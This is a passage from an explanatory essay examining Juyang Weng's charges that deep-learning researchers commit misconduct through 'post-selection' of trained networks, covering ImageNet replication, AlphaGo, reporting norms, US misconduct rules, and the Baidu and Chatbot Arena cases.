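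*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested this by running existing models on new photographs, collected by following the data set's original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. This seems at first to support Weng, because the drop is about as large as the 2012 winner's lead.

But the pattern of the drop does not fit his explanation. If repeated selection had gradually fitted the models to the old photographs, part of each later improvement would have been false, and a one-point gain on the old photographs should have come with a gain of less than a point on the new ones. Instead, it came with a gain of more than a point. The models also ranked in almost exactly the same order on both sets. The researchers concluded that repeated selection was an unlikely cause and that the new photographs were probably slightly harder.

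So the old scores overstated the models' accuracy on the new photographs, but mostly for a reason other than post-selection. The stable ranking is strong evidence against the Lost-Luck theorem as a general claim. If the leading models had only been lucky with the old photographs, they should have lost their lead on the new ones. This doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that choosing between seeds of one design often gains almost nothing, because these models differ in design.

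### AlphaGo and selection during a match

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in 2017, according to the University of Alberta's *computer go* page. Weng suspects that people behind the scenes chose among several AlphaGo networks during the games, which he calls post-selection "on the fly".

In his first complaint to *Nature*, Weng argues that because the organisers did not explicitly ban people from interacting with the program, the human player faced an unknown number of people with computers. The missing ban would show only that the rules allowed interference. He adds that Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, complained of human interference in that match. But Kasparov was accusing another company's chess computer team, long before AlphaGo existed.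 Weng's complaint doesn't identify any move in the Go matches that he thinks a person chose.

Weng has also changed his account of what he is alleging. In his theoretical paper of August 2022, he wrote that he "does not claim" that post-selection took place in the matches against Kasparov, Lee or Ke. In December 2022, he wrote that he had "alleged that humans did post-selections from multiple AlphaGo networks", and cited the August paper for this allegation, even though he had declined to make it there.

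It is also unclear how selection during a game would work. Nobody knows the result of a Go game until it ends, and then only for the moves played, so there are no errors to compare during play. Someone choosing between two networks at move 80 would need another way to tell which proposed move was better. Their own judgement would help only if they could spot mistakes the program missed. They could instead rely on the networks' estimates of the chance of winning, but AlphaGo already had a "value network" for that. Secret human help would make a match between a person and a machine unfair, but it would not be the selection bias that Weng's theorems describe.

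DeepMind did choose between versions before the matches. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, described separate versions for the games against Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, according to Andy Okun's report from the Ke Jie match. A version that DeepMind picked for its results in practice games may well have looked better in those games than it was. But the match came after that choice, against an opponent whose moves had played no part in it and who was trying to find the program's weaknesses. This makes the match a fresh test, like running the chosen network once on unseen photographs. Weng accepts part of this point in the August 2022 paper, where he says that an open competition "is different" because the test data arrive during play.

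Eight games are a small sample. If each had been a coin toss, AlphaGo would have had a 3.5% chance of winning at least seven. But between the two matches, IBTimes UK reported, it also played on Go websites as "Master" and won more than 60 games against leading professionals without a loss. The chance of winning 60 straight coin tosses is below 10^−18, so luck can't explain the record. The games don't rule out human help, though, because they were anonymous and online.

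DeepMind published commentaries on all five games against Lee, including the program's assessments of the position during play, according to *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (American Go E-Journal, 2016). Someone looking for interference could check those assessments for an abrupt shift, which might appear if the network was changed in the middle of a game, although DeepMind itself supplied the data.

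Weng makes the same accusation about IBM's Project Debater, a program that debates people aloud. He bases it on his claim that at least four people could interact with the program during the contest.

Later Go programs made it possible to test DeepMind's methods without relying on DeepMind. Facebook released ELF OpenGo in 2018 with its code and trained weights, and it won all 20 of its games against four top Korean professionals. Leela Zero and KataGo, also open source, reached superhuman strength with methods based on DeepMind's published work. Anyone can run these programs at home against a new opponent, with no human helping the program. They cannot show what happened during the match with Lee Sedol, but they remove the main reason for suspicion, Weng's belief that such networks could not play that well on their own.

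## Where legitimate model selection ends and misconduct begins

If someone proved that a laboratory had picked its published network from hundreds of candidates, whether that was wrong would still depend on which data the laboratory used for the choice and what it told its readers. The accepted practice is to choose a network using validation data and test it on data not used for the choice, however many networks the laboratory tried.

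The laboratory with 20 networks from the earlier example can illustrate the alternatives.

| What the laboratory does | Usual view | Weng's complaints to journals, 2021–23 | Weng's 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the winner's 5% error on fresh test photographs | Correct | Allowed, if it also publishes the pass rate and all 20 test errors | Statistically invalid, and misconduct if it leaves out the other networks |
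| Presents the winner's 4% validation error as a test result | Wrong | Grounds for retraction | Misconduct |
| Runs all 20 on the test photographs and publishes the lowest error as a test result | Wrong | Grounds for retraction | Misconduct, and ethically worse than using validation data |
| Doesn't mention runs that failed | Depends on what it claims | Grounds for retraction | Misconduct |

Weng and his opponents agree about mislabelled validation scores and selection on the test set, but disagree about honest selection and failed runs. Weng has changed his position on honest selection.

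### How Weng's position on validation data changed

In his later complaint to *Nature*, Weng sets out a protocol for researchers who must train many systems. They check every trained system on the validation set and publish the share that pass, which he calls the validation rate. They then run all the systems on the test set, including those that failed validation, and publish the average error, the standard deviation, the lowest and highest errors and the quartiles, along with the size of every network and the computing power it uses. The same protocol appears in *Data Deletions in AI Papers in Science since 2015* (Weng, 2021). Weng here treats choosing on validation data as legitimate and incomplete reporting as misconduct.

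The protocol lets researchers search hyperparameters without publishing the errors for every setting. They may instead declare that every setting started from the same random seed, so that the search did not also hide a search for lucky seeds.

In August 2022, Weng wrote to the president of the engineering society IEEE, in *Misconducts in "Deep Learning" and Tolerance to new science of AMD* (Weng, 2022), that results become extremely exaggerated only when researchers both delete data and test on training data, and that either one alone is "far from enough".

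By 2024 Weng had dropped most of this. He still ranks selection on test data as ethically worse than selection on validation data, because the researchers should never have had the test data. But he calls both misconduct, and he concludes that choosing trained systems by their validation errors is "statistically invalid" in general. A shared seed no longer helps, since he now counts tuned hyperparameters as random too. The paper isn't entirely consistent, though. In a passage on evolutionary methods, Weng asks for a separate test set to evaluate the luckiest network, which is the accepted practice.

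Weng's treatment of the Super Learner shows how little a fresh test would now change his mind. Mark van der Laan and colleagues proposed this statistical method in 2007. It weights many candidate models so that their combination has the lowest cross-validated error. In a passage that Weng quotes, they describe simulations with 200 observations for learning and 5,000 for evaluation. If the method set its weights using the 200, the 5,000 were a large, fresh test. Weng assumes that they were validation data, and adds that if there was a test, its error "would still be about the average over all the candidates". That prediction comes from the Lost-Luck theorem, which fails whenever the candidates really differ, and a measured test error could refute the prediction. So his objection to ordinary model selection now rests on a mistaken theorem, and no longer depends on anyone having been dishonest.

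### Reporting every network

The 2024 reporting rule is shorter than the earlier protocol. It requires only the average error of all the trained networks, plus the lowest, lower-quartile, median, upper-quartile and highest errors. Weng now asks for errors on the validation set, whereas in the complaints he asked for errors on the test set. This makes the rule easy to follow, because the laboratory already has those errors and, as Weng points out, has already trained the networks.

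Qiu supports something similar in IEEE CDS Newsletters. His proof concerns only a laboratory that never uses a test set, but he recommends publishing the number of candidates and all their validation errors even when researchers tune by hand. A reader could then see how much a method depends on a good start and how much computing went into finding one. Hand-tuned candidates are hard to count because the process leaves abandoned and half-finished runs, so Qiu suggests treating their number as large and unknown.

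The average is a poor choice for the main figure, though, because users run only the chosen network and the average depends on candidates that nobody would use. Suppose the laboratory had tried one more learning rate with four seeds, and all four networks had errors of 90%. The average validation error would rise from 6% to 20%, although the chosen network would be the same. The laboratory could just as easily lower the average by training more networks with its best settings. The four failures would hardly change the median, so the five positions are more informative than the average that Weng puts first.

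In his first complaint to *Nature*, Weng asked for retraction wherever the published performance was "considerably better than the average performance of all trained systems". This laboratory might have to retract its paper under that condition, since a test error of 5% against an average of about 20% would surely qualify. The condition penalises a laboratory for choosing a good system, even if it tested that system fairly.

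In the later complaint to *Nature*, Weng addresses why rejected networks should count: "A customer cannot afford to validate the technology (like a vaccine) himself." This answer would work if every customer had to train a network from a new seed, but a manufacturer can validate one network and give every customer an identical copy. The vaccine example also fits his argument poorly. A manufacturer drops the candidates that fail and then runs a trial of the one it means to sell, and patients want to know the result of that trial rather than the average over abandoned candidates.

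The answer makes more sense for machines that go on learning after the sale, the kind Weng hopes to build. In the same complaint he describes an impractical product whose trained "lives" nearly all cause accidents, except the luckiest. An owner can't exchange their machine for the luckiest one, so the spread between training runs would matter a great deal.

### Whether Weng's own networks meet the standard

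Weng exempts Cresceptron and the Developmental Networks from the charge because they add neurons automatically, and because a Developmental Network computes its weights directly instead of repeatedly correcting them. In 2024 he added the requirement that a learner generate its own architecture hyperparameters by a formula that has only one possible result.

It is doubtful that Weng's own networks meet this standard. Wu's experiment with the simulated walker included one Developmental Network, DN-2, alongside the 30 conventional ones. In IEEE CDS Newsletters, Weng explains that DN-2 could not reach a much lower error because its resources were very limited, and that its training covered location only coarsely, as left, right, middle or free. People made those choices, and if they compared the errors of several sizes before settling on one, they tuned by hand, which Weng calls misconduct when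 others do it. The same applies to the step from DN-2 to DN-3, a later version that he mentions in his letter to IEEE. There is no evidence that anyone made such comparisons. But Weng tells readers of the journal complaints that if a paper does not address the matter, it is reasonable to assume that its authors selected on the test set, and that assumption would count against his own networks too.

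Wu trained only one DN-2. Under Weng's theory, a second would have turned out nearly the same. Wu could have tested this with 30 runs using different seeds, but he reports the spread only for the conventional networks. Wu also built the simulated environment himself, so he held the test data. Weng's rule is that an independent agency must hold the test data, so by that rule the experiment contained no test, yet Weng praises it as the first new test of a post-selected system.

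### The legal meaning of misconduct

In the United States, research misconduct has a legal definition, and leaving out data can fall under it. The National Science Foundation's *Research Misconduct* (2002), which covers research the agency funds in computer science and other fields, defines falsification to include "omitting data or results such that the research is not accurately represented". The US health department uses the same words in its newer rule for biomedical research, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) and applies to allegations received since January 2026. Both rules exclude honest error and differences of opinion. A finding also requires a significant departure from the research community's accepted practices, intentional, knowing or reckless conduct, and proof that misconduct is more likely than not. Neither rule would normally cover work that a company such as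 DeepMind funds itself, but Weng's use of the word "misconduct" can be tested against their definitions.

A laboratory that selects a network by its test-set score and knowingly presents that score as if the test data had played no part in the selection could well be guilty of falsification. Whether leaving out failed runs also counts as falsification depends on what the paper claims. If it claims that a training method reliably gives an error of 5%, but half the runs collapsed, the omission misrepresents the research. If it claims only that one published network has an error of 5%, the failed runs do not make that untrue. Choosing a network on validation data and then testing it fairly does not fit the definition of falsification.

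Weng insists that almost everyone does post-selection, which makes a finding of misconduct harder to reach, because a practice that the whole field follows is not a departure from accepted practice. But the health department's definition of accepted practices includes "commonly accepted professional codes or norms", and researchers can share a norm that many of them break. Keeping test data out of model selection is such a norm, though it is much less clear that listing every failed run is one.

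Weng also reverses the burden of proof. In his complaints, authors must supply their programs and data and have other laboratories confirm the results to deny the charge. In the *Nature* version, those laboratories include Weng's own. Under the health department's rule, the institution or the department must prove misconduct. If researchers say they have records but refuse to hand them over, the refusal is evidence against them. The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

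A researcher's state of mind is usually the hardest part of misconduct to prove. Weng argues that a warning removes the excuse of ignorance. He says in IEEE CDS Newsletters that he alerted a company's upper management, and that if the company keeps publishing post-selected results, this amounts to "willful cheating", even if its first paper was a naive mistake.

According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), which explains the health department's rule, researchers act recklessly if they know of a risk of falsification and are indifferent to it. A warning can make that risk known. But neither a departure from accepted practice nor a failure to take enough care shows recklessness by itself, and a manager's knowledge doesn't establish what the authors knew. The content of the warning matters most. Researchers who learn that they selected on their test set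 and still publish the score as a clean test have little defence, whereas those who find the error in Weng's Lost-Luck theorem and keep choosing models on validation data simply disagree with him.

### Baidu and Chatbot Arena

Two cases from outside Weng's campaign have much better evidence. In the first, the Chinese company Baidu evaded ImageNet's limit of two test submissions a week, and the organisers could count its submissions. According to ImageNet, the team submitted at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015, including more than 40 times in five days. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions over the whole period. The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record low error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft.

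Luck could explain much of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. On 100,000 test photographs, an error rate of 4.6% has a standard error of 0.066 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good systems with independent mistakes would look better than it was by about 2.75 standard errors, or 0.18 points. Systems from one team share many of their mistakes, so luck alone probably gave Baidu less than this, but the team could also have used the scores to guide its tuning. On the same assumptions, the best of the 48 permitted submissions would have looked better than it was by 0.15 points, so the limit gave little protection against this kind of luck. Baidu's conduct was plainly wrong because the team got around a known rule that its competitors had to follow.

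The organisers asked the team to stay out of the contest for a year and said it would be unfair to compare its results with others', according to *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015). Baidu at first apologised for a "mistake", as quoted in Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015). Its review later found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the submission limit, and it dismissed Ren Wu, the lead author of the paper on the system, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules*. The Baidu case involved an explicit rule, a log of submissions and an admission, and Weng has produced nothing comparable for the papers he accuses.

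Chatbot Arena is closer to Weng's lottery. Visitors to this website compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one, and the site ranks chatbots by these votes. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an undisclosed policy, which mainly benefited Meta, Google and Amazon, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that means winning about 64% of comparisons on the site's chess-style scale. The researchers then entered several private variants on the real site and found that a company could gain even from nearly identical models, or from identical ones whose scores differed only by luck.

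Chatbot Arena permitted the companies' procedure, so the word "misconduct" is harder to apply to them, but people who consulted the ranking could not know how many versions a company had tested. The case also shows a gap in Weng's demand for independent testing, because ImageNet's organisers held the labels and Chatbot Arena collected the votes, yet companies could still try many systems and present one. An independent examiner also has to limit the attempts and publish all of them, or score the chosen system again on new data.

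### What came of the complaints

In June 2021, Weng complained to *Nature* about 15 papers, mainly asking their authors to explain how many systems they had trained and how those had performed. By February 2023 the list had grown to 25, and he was asking the editor to retract them all. In the November 2022 revision of his complaint to *Science*, he asked for the retraction of 16 papers. In his complaint to *Communications of the ACM*, which concerned only the 2012 ImageNet winners, he suggested giving them 30 days to prove their results.

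Weng's long lists of papers weaken his case. He doesn't go through the papers one by one, and writes that authors and readers should be able to see for themselves how the charges apply. The *Nature* list includes a review article on deep learning and a news feature on protein folding by the journalist Ewen Callaway, who was reporting on other people's networks and had none of his own to select or hide. The *Science* list also includes a news item, about software that identifies anonymous chess players.

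Weng says that an editor at *Nature* contacted authors and that none of those who replied denied having a post-selection stage. This is a minor admission at most, because choosing a model on validation data is normal practice and most of them would have had no reason to deny it.

The Association for Computing Machinery investigated Weng's complaint about the work behind the 2018 Turing Award. Weng says little about its report and mentions no finding in his favour. The association's publishing arm later released his conference paper *Is "Deep Learning" Fraudulent in Statistics?*, which had 31 downloads and no citations by February 2025.

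The president of the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society appointed a committee in 2022 after Weng complained of misconduct in deep learning and of intolerance towards his own field, autonomous mental development. According to his letter to IEEE, the committee denied only that the misconduct had caused the intolerance, a causal link he had not claimed, and did not address either complaint separately. The society's 2023 president suggested "education", but Weng saw no resulting programme.

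Weng also invited LeCun, Bengio, Hinton and Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT language models, to reply in IEEE CDS Newsletters, but none of them did. Only Qiu, Wu and Soham Sarode, whose contribution mostly summarizes Weng's argument, responded. Weng put Qiu's article through 37 rounds of review, so the exchange was hardly an outside assessment. He also says the editor of another journal told him informally that the deep learning articles were "bad papers or bad reviews", which is a criticism of quality and much milder than Weng's charge.

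None of the complaints is known to have led to a retraction or a finding of misconduct. They may still have been investigated. Under the health department's rule, for example, institutions must limit who learns the names of accused researchers until they have decided a case, so an inquiry that ended early could remain unknown to the public.
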